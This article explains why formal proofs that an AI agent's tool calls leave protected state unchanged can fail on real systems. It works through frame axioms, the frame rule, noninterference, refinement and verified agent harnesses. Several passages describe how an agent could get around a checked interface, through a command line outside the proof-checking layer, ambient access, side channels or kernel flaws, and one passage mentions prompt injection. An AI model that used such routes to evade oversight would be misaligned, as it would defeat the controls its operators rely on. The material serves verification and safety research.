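# Unmodeled channels and the limits of proofs that an agent's actions have no side effects

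## What does it mean to prove that an action has no side effects?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that acts on other systems by running commands, editing files, placing orders and sending messages. A side effect of an action is a change it makes to anything other than its intended target. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually in a form that a computer can check, that a system has some property. A formal proof that an action has no side effects shows that some specified part of the system stays the same whenever the agent takes that action.

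Agents cause unwanted changes even when nobody asks them to do harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 language models on 201 ordinary email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model wrote something that the user had not authorised. Much of that came from ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counts any write before a clarifying question as a violation. But even on the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs exceeded what the user had authorised. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied reports of agents damaging or leaking files and found that 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on.

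A benchmark measures how often an action has side effects in the runs that somebody tried. A proof covers every run, including those nobody thought of, but only within a model of the system. For example, if the real action can reach the payroll files by a route that the model omits (an unmodeled channel), it can still change them even though the theorem is true.

### A change relative to what?

The state of a system is its complete condition at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do that may change that state. A proof about a real server deals with an environment model rather than the server's full state. The model is a formal description made up of a set of possible states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the next state for each action in each state. The protected state is the part of the world that an action must leave unchanged. A frame condition is a formal statement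 of what an action does not change.

Somebody has to choose the protected part, because "it changes nothing else" is never literally true of an action. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed this with an invented property, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's refrigerator is on, so switching the refrigerator off changes a property of every particle in the universe.

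Listing the forbidden changes works badly. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, argue that a marking scheme written before a web task often cannot anticipate unrequested extras, such as a warranty bought along with a product, so their checker looks for them in a separate pass over the finished run. *Task Success Is Not Enough* lists the permitted writes instead. It measures damage as the set of writes the agent made, minus those the user authorised and a small allowance for bookkeeping. Someone has to decide what belongs in the authorised set and the allowance. The difference between an acceptable change and an excessive one can be small. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, treats making a script executable as something a user may well have requested, but making it writable by everyone as excess.

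The other choice is the baseline, the course of events to compare the outcome with. Suppose a payroll clerk raises a salary while the agent is writing a report. Comparing the server before and after the agent's action shows a changed payroll file, but comparing it with what would have happened without the action shows no difference in that file, since the clerk would have made the edit anyway. People who talk about side effects normally mean the comparison with inaction, although many proofs compare only before and after. The two comparisons agree in a model where only the agent can change anything, but they differ when other people and programs also make changes on the machine.

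### One report file among payroll files

For example, a server might hold payroll files and one report file, and an agent might be allowed only to replace the report's contents.

Let F be the set of file names, r the name of the report, and P the set of names of payroll files, with r not in P. A state s is a map from file names to contents, so that s(f) is what file f contains. The action write(c) takes state s to a new state s′, where

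s′(r) = c, and s′(f) = s(f) for every f ≠ r.

The frame condition for the payroll files is

s′(p) = s(p) for every state s, every content c and every p in P.

For any p in P, p ≠ r because r is not in P. The definition of write(c) then gives s′(p) = s(p), which proves the claim. Repeating this step extends the proof to any number of writes in a row.

The proof holds whatever c is and whatever the agent's reason for choosing it. The payroll files in the model keep their contents even if the agent is confused, hostile, or a neural network that nobody understands. This is a large part of the proof's appeal for language models, whose choices are hard to predict. The proof does require isolation, which means that the agent can affect the system only through the actions the proof considers. If the agent also has a command line, the theorem no longer covers what it does.

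The proof is also very short, because whoever defined write(c) built the conclusion into the definition. The proof doesn't show that an actual server behaves that way. That depends on whether the model allows every change that can really occur (coverage), whether the recorded state stays accurate while actions run (fidelity), and whether the permitted states are in fact safe (adequacy).

### Frame axioms

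Logic-based AI lacked a compact way to write clauses like "s′(f) = s(f) for every f ≠ r". John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this famous difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the frame problem with two actions, painting an object and moving it. One formula specifies the object's colour after it is painted, and another specifies its position after it is moved. If a red object is painted blue and then moved to the garden, classical logic lets us conclude from these formulas that it is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither formula rules out that moving an object changes its colour.

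The obvious fix is to add frame axioms, which state what an action doesn't change. For example, moving an object doesn't change its colour, and painting it doesn't change its position. Most actions don't change most properties, so M actions and N properties require nearly M × N axioms. An agent with 40 tools, on a system with 1,000 recorded properties, would need close to 40,000.

Logicians wanted to replace them with a single rule, the common sense law of inertia: assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a formula never removes a conclusion. An exception to inertia has to remove one. For example, if somebody moves an object into a pot of paint, we must withdraw the conclusion that its color stayed the same. It took years of work on logics with default assumptions to more or less solve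 the technical problem.

Inertia rules are still in use. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) includes them in a formal theory for agent harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools. If a basic property existed before an action and none of the action's effects sets its new value, only that property's inertia rule can supply one, so the property keeps its old value. These rules make it easy to state that everything else stays the same, but they don't protect against something the model leaves out, such as a pot of paint that nobody thought of.

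### The frame rule

Frame axioms assume that different names refer to different things. On a real server, the report's name might be a link to a payroll file. Then r is not in P, as the proof requires, but writing to the report still changes the payroll file.

Separation logic, a method for proving properties of programs that modify memory, handles the same problem with memory addresses. Its basic statement, {p} c {q}, means that if p holds before command c runs, then c touches only memory allocated to it, and q holds if c finishes. Reynolds's *Separation Logic* (2002) starts from an older principle, the rule of constancy, which allows us to infer {p and t} c {q and t} from {p} c {q} if c does not modify any variable in t. Suppose c stores the number 4 at address x, and t is the statement that address y holds 3. The command changes a memory cell but not the variables x and y, so the rule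 implies that address y still holds 3, which is false if x and y are the same address.

Peter O'Hearn proposed the frame rule as a replacement. It uses a stronger "and", written ∗. The statement p ∗ t means that memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, where p holds of one part and t of the other. The rule is

from {p} c {q}, infer {p ∗ t} c {q ∗ t},

again on condition that c modifies no variable on which t depends.

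Reynolds explains why the frame rule works. The memory splits into a part h₀, where p holds, and a part h₁, where t holds. If c touched a cell in h₁, then running c on h₀ alone would hit a missing cell and abort, which {p} c {q} rules out. So c leaves h₁ unchanged, and t still holds afterwards.

O'Hearn (2019) explains in *Separation Logic* that the frame rule is named in homage to the frame problem. A command's footprint is the set of cells it accesses, and its specification needs to mention only those cells. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg state footprints explicitly in frame conditions, which specify what a command may write, read and allocate.

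For the report file, the starting condition becomes "report ∗ payroll", which means that the two occupy separate storage. If the report is a link to a payroll file, the condition is false and the theorem does not apply. This improves on the map from names to contents, which cannot represent the link. Somebody still has to establish that the storage is separate on the actual machine.

### Noninterference

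Computer security researchers asked a different question, about what one party can notice of another. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a system as a machine with users, commands, states and outputs. Take any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and strike out every command from a group of users G. The group G does not interfere with another group G′ if every user in G′ sees the same output after the shortened sequence as after the full one. In symbols, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

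out(w, u) = out(w without G's commands, u).

The definition includes the baseline, because the shortened sequence describes a world in which G never acted. SRI, the institute where researchers developed the theory, credits it with giving military multilevel security policies a formal basis.

In Goguen and Meseguer's first example, the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F do not interfere with user u. This means that no use of those commands can change what u reads from F. If F did not exist at the start, the system will always report to u that there is no such file, even if someone has since created it.

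In the report-file model, the agent does not interfere with a clerk who can read only the payroll files, because the clerk would see the same contents if all the agent's writes were removed. If the clerk also has a command that displays free disk space, the agent does interfere, even though no payroll file has changed. Whether the agent interferes therefore depends on what the model counts as output. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function contains everything the system gives to users. They acknowledge that users can presumably learn things outside the system, but they do not try to describe how.

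Frame axioms and the frame rule, as used here, concern only changes to state. They protect the integrity of the payroll files, meaning that the files keep their proper contents, but not their confidentiality, which is about who learns what. If the agent were also able to read the payroll files, it could copy every salary into the report without violating the frame condition. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that 17% of the harmful operations in the reports it examined were leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys, and a leak need not alter the file that held the secret.

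Noninterference can express both integrity and confidentiality, depending on its direction. The payroll data have integrity with respect to the agent if the agent's commands do not affect what payroll users see. The data are confidential from the agent if the payroll users' commands do not affect what the agent sees.

### Measures for learned agents

In AI safety, side effects first drew attention as a fault of training. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that an objective which covers one aspect of an environment may express indifference to the rest. Later research tried to penalise side effects without a list of protected things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted from an agent's reward a penalty for deviating from a baseline state. They found that a bad baseline produces bad behaviour. When the baseline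 was the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant had a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. When the baseline was a world in which the agent never acted, it could rescue a vase from the belt, collect its reward and put the vase back to break. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems. Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average over all states x of max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0), where b is the baseline state, s is the current state, and R(s, x) scores how readily the agent can get from s to x. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with attainable utility. They summed |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| over a set of auxiliary goals, where Qᵢ is how well the agent could still do on goal i after action a, or after doing nothing (∅). Both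 groups tested their measures in small grid worlds, where a low penalty is evidence of cautious behaviour but proves nothing about any particular file. More recently, Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, returned to using a list, in order to insure agents' actions. Chen defines an action as having side effects if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the probabilities for at least one designated external component, such as a ledger, a database or a set of permissions, and the agent cannot freely and at once reverse the change.

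### What the file example leaves out

The model of the report file is a map from names to contents. A real server has a good deal that the map lacks:

- **Time.** A write takes time, and other programs may have to wait for it. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) makes a similar omission by definition. An agent's reasoning steps use up computation and wall-clock time there but leave the external state alone, even though that state includes server load.
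- **Disk space.** In the map every report fits, however long. Reynolds likewise assumes infinitely many memory addresses, and Goguen and Meseguer call unlimited storage a "convenient fiction". A report that fills a real disk may leave no room for the next payroll run.
- **Logs.** The server may record each write in a log, so an action that changes "one file" changes at least two.
- **Jobs triggered by file changes.** A backup or import script may start when the report changes, and it may have permission to write to the payroll files.
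- **Hardware.** The contents sit in physical memory and on a physical drive, and the processor that handles the report may handle the payroll too.

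## Why does such a proof depend on what the model contains?

Of the things missing from the file map, a job that starts when a file changes is the easiest to analyse. A system with two numbers is enough to show how such a job affects a proof.

### A job that nobody listed

Suppose the system stores the numbers x and p. The agent may set x to anything, and p is protected. The model has one action, set(v), which takes the state (x, p) to (x′, p′), where

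x′ = v and p′ = p.

The frame condition is that p′ = p for every starting state and every v. It follows directly from the definition, as it did for the report file.

The real machine runs a job that copies x into p whenever x changes. Suppose x = 0 and p = 7, and the agent calls set(5). The result is x = 5 and p = 7 in the model, but x = 5 and p = 5 on the machine. The protected number has changed even though the proof contains no mistake.

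Now add the job to the model. If the copy may run at any time before the action counts as finished, the rule becomes

x′ = v and (p′ = p or p′ = v).

The frame condition is now false, for example when p = 7 and v = 5, so no sound checker will accept a proof of it. The proof should fail, and an engineer who sees it fail on those values can find the job and remove it, or stop claiming that p is safe. The engineer could also make the frame condition true again by allowing set(v) only when v already equals p, but then the agent could do almost nothing.

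It matters how we model the job. If we add it as a separate action, copy, with x′ = x and p′ = x, and leave the definition of set(v) alone, we can still prove that set(v) leaves p unchanged, because on its own it does. To catch the problem, we need a theorem about sequences of actions, such as noninterference. Starting from x = 0 and p = 7, the sequence set(5), copy ends with p = 5, while copy alone ends with p = 0. The agent's command changes what a reader of p sees, so the agent interferes. Even a complete list of actions is therefore not enough if the theorem only covers each action separately.

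### The argument

The toy system is an instance of a general argument:

1. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain definitions and assumptions.
2. In a proof that an action has no side effects, the definitions describe the changes of state that the model allows.
3. The proof therefore supports a conclusion about the real system only if we have reason to think that the model allows every change that can really occur.
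4. Whether it does is a fact about the real system, and a proof about the model alone cannot establish it.

So the proof can be valid while the real action changes the protected state.

To put this formally, write D(a, s, s′) if action a can lead from state s to state s′ in the model, and E(a, s, s′) if it can do so in reality. The theorem is

D(a, s, s′) implies s′(p) = s(p), for all s and s′.

What we want to know is whether

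E(a, s, s′) implies s′(p) = s(p), for all s and s′.

The missing step is coverage, the condition that E(a, s, s′) implies D(a, s, s′). In the toy system, the change from (0, 7) to (5, 5) is in E but not in D, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Coverage is sufficient but not necessary. If the unlisted job doubled x instead of copying it, coverage would fail and p would still be safe, but the proof would give us no reason to think so.

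All applied mathematics depends on models, including a structural engineer's calculations for a bridge. But an engineer who underestimates a load by 1% usually gets an answer that is only slightly wrong, and a safety margin covers the error. A job omitted from the model can set p to any value, and the proof has no safety margin to cover that.

### Reiter's completeness assumption

Logicians working on the frame problem needed the same missing step, and Ray Reiter made it explicit in 1991. His proposed solution builds on ideas of Haas, Schubert and Pednault and stays within classical logic. It uses the situation calculus, a logical language for describing changing worlds in which every change results from a named action.

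Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, explain this dependence using an object that can break. The first step is to list the effects of actions: dropping the object breaks it if it is fragile, a bomb exploding next to it breaks it, and repairing it makes it unbroken. In general, for a fact F, let P(a, s) be the listed conditions under which action a makes F true in state s, and N(a, s) be the listed conditions under which a makes F false.

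So far nothing rules out other causes of breakage. Reiter's completeness assumption is that the listed causes are all the causes. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, write it as two axioms:

- If F was false and action a made it true, then P(a, s) held.
- If F was true and action a made it false, then N(a, s) held.

They point out that these are frame axioms in disguise. Turned around, the first becomes: if F was false and P(a, s) did not hold, F is still false. Two further assumptions are that P and N never hold together and that actions with different names are different actions. Everything about F then combines into one successor state axiom:

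F holds after a if and only if P(a, s), or F held before and N(a, s) does not hold.

An object is broken after an action if one of the listed causes broke it, or if it was already broken and nobody repaired it. The method needs one such axiom for each fact, one axiom for each action stating when it is possible, and the axioms about names. The agent with 40 tools and 1,000 recorded properties therefore needs about 1,040 axioms plus the name axioms, instead of close to 40,000.

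The frame condition in the toy system now comes from an empty list of causes that change p. If that list is complete, p keeps its value after every action. The copying job makes this completeness assumption false, so the axiom for p is false of the machine. The assumption is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the finished axiom. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) describes it as implicit in successor state axioms.

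Such a proof can fail if the model omits relevant events or effects. Brachman and Levesque list "no hidden exogenous actions" among the limitations of the basic situation calculus, meaning that it cannot represent events outside the list of named actions. Bacchus and colleagues add that general constraints on states can hide effects. If a system always keeps p equal to x, an action that changes x also changes p, even though the action's effect axiom mentions only x. They assume there are no such constraints, but note that later methods can compile some of them into the axioms.

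In *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, Schubert (1990) gives an example in which a robot drops an object, and the object breaks if it is fragile. To make the account of breaking complete, he adds the axiom that if an object breaks, then the robot dropped it. No general procedure derives this axiom from the effect of dropping, so someone has to know that it holds in that particular world. If the robot drops an object of unknown fragility, Schubert's axioms correctly leave open whether it broke. Methods that assume as little change as possible would conclude, without evidence, that the object is intact and therefore was not fragile.

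Schubert also noticed that other agents spoil inferences about what stays the same. If a robot can do only one thing at a time, an object it holds at the start of a walk is still in its hand at the end. That no longer follows if the robot can drop things while walking. His method works in a room where we know that a man, a robot and a cat are the only possible agents, and know everything they did. He doubted that there was any uniform way to decide which agents can affect which facts in a given domain. An engineer who models a server faces the same difficulty.

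### Recorded states and the world

Reiter's assumption concerns facts the theory mentions. A model can also fail because the recorded facts stop matching the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) treats both problems in one framework for AI agents. Before an agent calls a tool, it must supply a proof that the call respects a formal contract, which is a set of constraints the parties have agreed on. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

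They distinguish the world w from the state s. The world is the actual condition of the mailboxes, files, accounts and other systems involved, and the state is what the tools would report about the parts that matter to the contract. The relation ρ(w, s) holds when s is a valid description of w, which may be partial or cautious. In their example of a trading agent, a recorded quote is valid if the service reported that price at that time, even if the price has since moved. The recorded amount of money committed may be an upper bound on the actual amount.

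We also use two standards of good behaviour: C(s) means that the state s satisfies the contract, and Safe(w) means that the world w has the protection people wanted. Although C applies to single states, it can require that something stay unchanged, because the state may include history. In the toy system, the state could store the original value p₀, and C(s) could be p = p₀.

Each tool T has a model D_T(i, s, s′) that specifies which states s′ can occur during a call with input i from state s. E_T(i, s, s′) describes the real effects, including every intermediate state, the final state, and changes that other people and programs make during the call. The agent must prove that, from every compliant state s consistent with what it has seen, the model allows at least one s′ and every allowed s′ satisfies C.

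At least one s′ is required because "every outcome satisfies C" would be trivially true if the model allowed no outcomes. The proof would then hold no matter what the tool did.

Three conditions connect such a proof to the world. For any call that the model allows from state s:

- **Coverage:** E_T(i, s, s′) implies D_T(i, s, s′).
- **Fidelity:** if ρ(w, s), and the call can take (w, s) to (w′, s′), then ρ(w′, s′).
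- **Adequacy:** ρ(w, s) and C(s) together imply Safe(w). This one does not depend on the call.

Ciliberto and colleagues also assume that the proof checker is sound and that the Airlock runs as specified. Between calls, the Airlock runs a control step, which may wait, correct something or end the contract. They assume that this step starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant. Given all these assumptions, they prove that the world is safe at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests, and they provide a mechanised version of the proof in the proof assistant Lean. By coverage, each real state is among those covered by the accepted proof, so it satisfies C. By fidelity, the state remains a valid description of the world, and adequacy then implies that the world is safe.

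A proof that checks only the states before and after an operation can miss harm done in between. In *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, Jaeger and Hardin (2009) specify two doors that must never be open together, using the B method, a formal method widely used in industry. A malicious developer writes an operation that opens the first door, briefly opens the second if a secret condition holds, and locks the second again before finishing. The operation passes the proof because B requires an invariant to hold only before and after each operation. Likewise, a theorem that only compares p before and after a job would miss a job that overwrote p and then restored it, even if the payroll run read p in between.

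### An action outside the checked route

Suppose the agent also has a command line that bypasses the Airlock. At first, the recorded state describes the world and satisfies the contract. Then, while an approved call is replacing the report, the agent makes the world unsafe through the command line. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, which condition must have failed depends on what happened to the recorded state.

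For example, a server's recorded state might be a log of writes. The log describes the world if it includes every write to a payroll file. The contract forbids any payroll entry in the log, and the world is safe if the payroll files are unchanged.

First suppose that the agent's edit leaves no trace in the log. The state s is what it was before, so it still satisfies C. By adequacy, a compliant state can describe only a safe world. Since the new world w′ is unsafe, s no longer describes it. In symbols,

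C(s) and not Safe(w′) imply not ρ(w′, s).

The description was valid when the call began but became invalid while the call was running, so fidelity failed. Discovering the edit the next morning would not help, because the guarantee covered every instant.

If the server does log the edit, the log gains a payroll entry. The new state s′ describes the world correctly and violates the contract. But the call in progress is a report write, and its model allows only a report entry to appear. Coverage fails because the model omits the real change. If the model had included it, the agent could not have proved that the call was acceptable, and the Airlock would not have run it.

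Something important can also go wrong when the log is accurate and the contract is satisfied. Suppose people really care about staff receiving the right pay, and the agent alters a tax table that the payroll run reads. The log correctly shows the write, which the contract does not forbid. Adequacy has failed here because a compliant state describes an unsafe world.

No other cases are possible if the other assumptions hold, because the new state either fails to describe the new world, describes it and satisfies the contract, or describes it and violates the contract.

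Enlarging the model to include whatever the command line can do repairs the coverage failure. A proof that should fail now fails, just as one did after the copying job was added to the toy model. The fidelity failure remains, because D_T describes changes to the recorded state, and an edit that leaves the log unchanged adds no new change for D_T to include. Fixing that failure requires either making the log record such edits or removing the command line. Enlarging the model doesn't help with the tax table either, because there the contract itself has to change.

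Even the successful repair may keep the system safe only by preventing it from doing any work. If the command line is always available, the agent could write to a payroll file during any call. A complete model of each tool must then include an outcome that violates the contract, so none of the required proofs is possible and the Airlock rejects every request. The system may not even start, because the same write could happen during the Airlock's own control step, which must also preserve the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore prefer isolation, which here means taking the command line away.

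### Models that allow too much

A model over-approximates a system if it allows everything the system can do and perhaps more. Coverage requires exactly this kind of model. The extra outcomes cannot make an accepted proof misleading about C, because the proof must account for them too, but they can make harmless actions impossible to approve.

For example, suppose the job in the toy system copies x into p only when x is greater than 100. With an exact model, the agent can prove that set(5) doesn't change p. If the modeller doesn't know about the threshold and allows the copy after any change to x, the proof for set(5) fails when p = 7, although the real call is harmless. In the extreme case, the model allows any state to follow any other. The agent must then prove that every possible state satisfies the contract, which is true only if the contract forbids nothing.

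A rough model can still be good enough. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a tool that sends document d to recipient r. They write Sent(s) for the set of document and recipient pairs disclosed so far, and the model allows any s′ with

Sent(s) ⊆ Sent(s′) ⊆ Sent(s) ∪ {(d, r)}.

This covers a message that arrives, one that fails, and one that reveals only part of the document, as long as nothing else discloses documents during the call. It contains no details about mail servers. If the contract has a list of allowed pairs, the agent only has to prove that (d, r) is on the list.

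That model is useful because it specifies delivery loosely but strictly limits who can receive the document. Setting that limit requires knowing that the real system makes no other disclosure during the call. A modeller who doesn't know this can either allow more outcomes, which rules out useful actions, or omit those outcomes and hope they don't occur. Modellers are therefore always tempted to omit the routes that are hardest to bound.

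### The refinement paradox

For frame conditions, then, a model can safely allow changes that cannot really happen. If no change in D alters p, and D includes every real change, then no real change alters p. Noninterference does not always carry over from D to the real changes.

Engineers often prove a property of an abstract model and then refine the model, adding detail until it becomes a program. The model can leave choices open, which refinement then settles. Jaeger and Hardin give the example of an operation called go, whose specification lets it return either true or false. Always returning true is a valid refinement. Another valid refinement stores a private key as a number and, on each call, returns true if the number is even and false if it is odd, then halves the number, rounding down. If the key is 13, successive calls return false, true, false, false. An observer who reads false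 as 1 and true as 0 gets 1, 0, 1, 1, which is 13 in binary with the lowest digit first. The answers together reveal the key, even though the specification permits each of them.

Refinement can break noninterference because noninterference compares runs. *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* (Kammüller, 2024) defines noninterference for models with open choices, roughly, as the requirement that if two states look the same to an observer and one can move to a new state, the other can reach some state that looks the same as the new one. Refinement removes possible moves. If it removes the matching move, the two runs no longer look the same, even though each remaining run was legal in the abstract model. This is called the refinement paradox, though Jaeger and Hardin think "paradox" may be an overstatement, since refinement preserves the properties that a specification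 describes and was never meant to preserve properties of the specification itself.

The same thing can happen to the integrity of p. Suppose the modeller knows that some job changes p but not how, and so lets the job set p to any number. This model covers the copying job, and the frame condition correctly fails. But noninterference by the agent holds in the model, because p can become any number no matter what the agent does to x. On the machine, the job copies x into p, so the agent controls p completely. The conclusion that the agent has no influence over p is therefore false, even though coverage holds.

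Morgan (2006), in *The Shadow Knows*, responds by redefining refinement so that an implementation must reveal no more than its specification. The "shadow" of a hidden variable is the set of values an attacker cannot rule out, and a refinement that shrinks this set is not secure. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) similarly starts from a definition that requires a refinement to preserve the unwinding conditions, which apply to individual steps and together imply noninterference.

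Another response is to leave no choices open in the specification, which Jaeger and Hardin consider impractical. Such a specification also covers only the answers that an operation returns. Even when they fixed the returned list as a function of permitted data, a malicious developer could make the operation's waiting time depend on a password.

Kammüller adapts Morgan's shadow to a flight-tracking system. Aircraft avoid certain secret locations, and anyone who sees the detours can work out where those locations are. In the secured version, the public map shows each aircraft on its planned course and hides its real position. Kammüller proves noninterference for this version. But the aircraft still make the detours, and they broadcast their positions by radio. The attacker in the model sees only the data the system releases to them, so the proof does not cover an attacker with a radio receiver.

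### Four ways to be wrong

The receiver is an unmodeled channel. People also say that a verified system "failed" when something quite different went wrong, and the remedies differ. In the toy system, the possibilities are these:

| Failure | Example | Condition that fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodeled channel | An unlisted job copies x into p | Coverage or fidelity | Add the route to the model, or remove it from the machine |
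| Wrong specification | The theorem protects p, but payroll reads q | Adequacy | Prove something else |
| Bug in unverified code | The program for set(v) writes to the wrong address | Correct execution, or coverage | Fix the code |
| Unsound proof checker | The checker accepts p′ = p for an action that changes p in the model | Sound checking | Fix the checker and check again |

Only an unsound checker puts the theorem itself in doubt. In the other cases the theorem may be perfectly true.

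A specification can be wrong because of a simple oversight. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. A specification can also contradict itself, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Jaeger and Hardin specify a number v that equals both 0 and 1, and report that most tools for the B method would mark the specification as "100% proven". Writing a program would expose the problem, since no value of v satisfies the specification, but some certification levels require only a formal specification, not a formal implementation.

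The trusted computing base consists of the parts of a system that a proof assumes to be correct. It includes the proof checker and the unverified code the proof relies on. Even with a sound checker, a bug in the Airlock could replace a call's input after the proof was checked, and the proof would then apply to the original call, not the one that ran.

Jaeger and Hardin also describe a formal study of the B method's logic, which found that three elementary statements from the method's standard reference book could not be proved from the rules given there. One was that if two ordered pairs are equal, their first members are equal. Developers had built these statements into provers because they looked too obvious to check, and so had unknowingly added axioms. The study found no contradiction in the logic, but an unnoticed axiom could have introduced one, which would have allowed the provers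 to prove anything.

Bugs and unmodeled channels are less distinct than the table suggests. Real effects include everything a tool's code does, so a bug in the tool is a failure of coverage, just as the copying job is. The difference is whether the code does what its author intended. A programmer who writes to p through a wrong address has made a mistake, and correcting it makes the machine match the model. But the copying job may be working exactly as a colleague designed it, perhaps because another department needs p to follow x, in which case testing the code for set(v) by itself would find nothing to fix.

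## What do current verified agent systems leave outside their theorems?

Several other research groups published agent systems in 2025 and 2026 that put a checked layer between an agent and its tools, as the Airlock does in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. Their theorems cover the ordinary software that carries out a model's choices, but tend not to cover what happens after that software hands a request to a tool.

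### An AI that may choose any action

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify an agentic framework, the software that turns a model's output into file reads, tool calls and further steps. They assume nothing about the model's honesty or competence. They work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and declare the AI as a method with no body that returns a value of type Action. Since there is no body to inspect, the checker must allow any value of that type, which verification researchers call "havoc". Whatever it proves therefore holds for every such value.

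How much a proof shows depends heavily on the type that lists the kinds of action an agent can request. In PocketFlow, the small framework that Moon and Varshney verify, there are four, and the model can't add a fifth. If one of the four were "run this shell command", a proof could still be valid, but it would show very little, because a shell command can do almost anything.

The proof relates two state machines. In each, a step takes state s and an action a from the AI, emits a boundary event e, and moves to state s′. A boundary event represents an effect on the outside world, such as reading a file, and a rejected action produces an event with no effect. The policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is a condition on one step. The abstract machine M is the specification, and the concrete machine I describes how the framework operates. I refines M if there is a relation between their states, and another between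 their events, such that:

- The two starting states are related.
- Whenever related machines receive the same action, each step that I can take has a matching step in M, with a related event and a related next state.
- For each matched pair of steps, if M's step satisfies M's policy, then I's step satisfies I's policy.

The soundness theorem is that if I refines M, and M obeys its policy under every sequence of actions, then every run of I obeys its policy, whatever chose the actions. Any run of I starts in a state that matches M's starting state, and each of its steps matches a step of M with the same action, so we can build a matching run of M step by step. That run obeys M's policy by assumption, so by the third condition the run of I obeys its policy too. The refinement paradox does not apply because Π concerns the steps of a single run and never compares runs. For the same reason, the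 theorem does not establish noninterference.

PocketFlow's policy allows reads only under a chosen workspace folder, calls only to tools on an approved list, and steps only up to a limit. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check the proof for each path through the framework. The policy governs requests, so if an approved tool sends email, the theorem shows that the tool was on the list, but not what else it changed when it ran. To conclude that payroll files, for example, are safe, we would also need to know what every approved tool does.

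### Effect exclusivity

The concrete machine I is still a model, and a corollary connects it to the deployed program. If every externally visible effect of the running system corresponds to an event in I, then all those effects obey the policy. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity. It combines isolation with coverage, neither of which Dafny checks.

Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their theorem does not cover direct calls to Python functions, calls into code in other languages, or "ambient" access, meaning file and network access that the agent's process already has. It also excludes effects of concurrency, bugs in the Python runtime, flaws in the operating system's kernel, and hardware faults. The concrete machine does not represent timing or other side channels, which carry information through by-products of a computation rather than its output. Moon and Varshney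 compare this to the hardware faults that the proof of seL4, a verified kernel, excludes.

For the layers below the framework, Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox, which restricts what the whole process can do. But engineers audit ordinary sandboxes rather than proving them correct, and the sandboxes depend on the kernel. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let a program gain extra privileges and went undiscovered for nearly a decade.

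Moon and Varshney name three ways for a deployed system to fail: the refinement proof may fail, a real effect may bypass the modeled interface, or the policy may not capture what people wanted. Dafny detects only the first. Their own experiment produced an example of the third. They used language models to write the specifications, starting from a fixed template. For one agent, the template had no field for the effect that mattered. A model with access to the agent's code left the nearest field empty, so the safety condition applied to nothing and was trivially true. The specification passed all three automatic quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof. They propose a further check that every safety condition applies to something that can occur.

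They also argue that this guarantee, unlike one based on training the model to behave well, does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which covers every action in the type, and I stays the same whichever model is plugged in. But effect exclusivity is a claim about the deployment, and our evidence for it may well weaken as models improve. If there is a route around the interface, a weak agent may never find it, so a year without incidents is little evidence of what a stronger agent would do on the same machine.

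### Skills, contracts and memory

Other proofs from 2026 have similar limits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the language model as an adversary and aims to prove that a skill, a reusable package of instructions and scripts for an agent, stays within its permitted capabilities. The property applies at the interface that dispatches tool calls, assumes a correct runtime, and does not cover timing, power use or network metadata.

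*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) uses Lean to check that its conclusions follow from the encoded definitions. Applying those conclusions to a deployment requires explicit assumptions that Lean does not check, such as the completeness of the kernel hooks that intercept operations.

*PerMIT* (2026) presents Lean-checked theorems about the integrity of an agent's stored memory. The first gap arises even before the model is compared with the real world, because no machine has checked that the Lean model matches the semantics in the paper. The paper instead lists the differences between the two and argues that they are harmless.

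### Labels on data

Information-flow control starts from the data rather than the actions. In AI agents, it is mainly used against prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions that somebody planted in a text it reads, such as an email. The system labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret. Combined data gets the stricter label of each kind, so a document that includes a salary and a paragraph from the web is both secret and untrusted. A monitor checks the labels before a tool runs.

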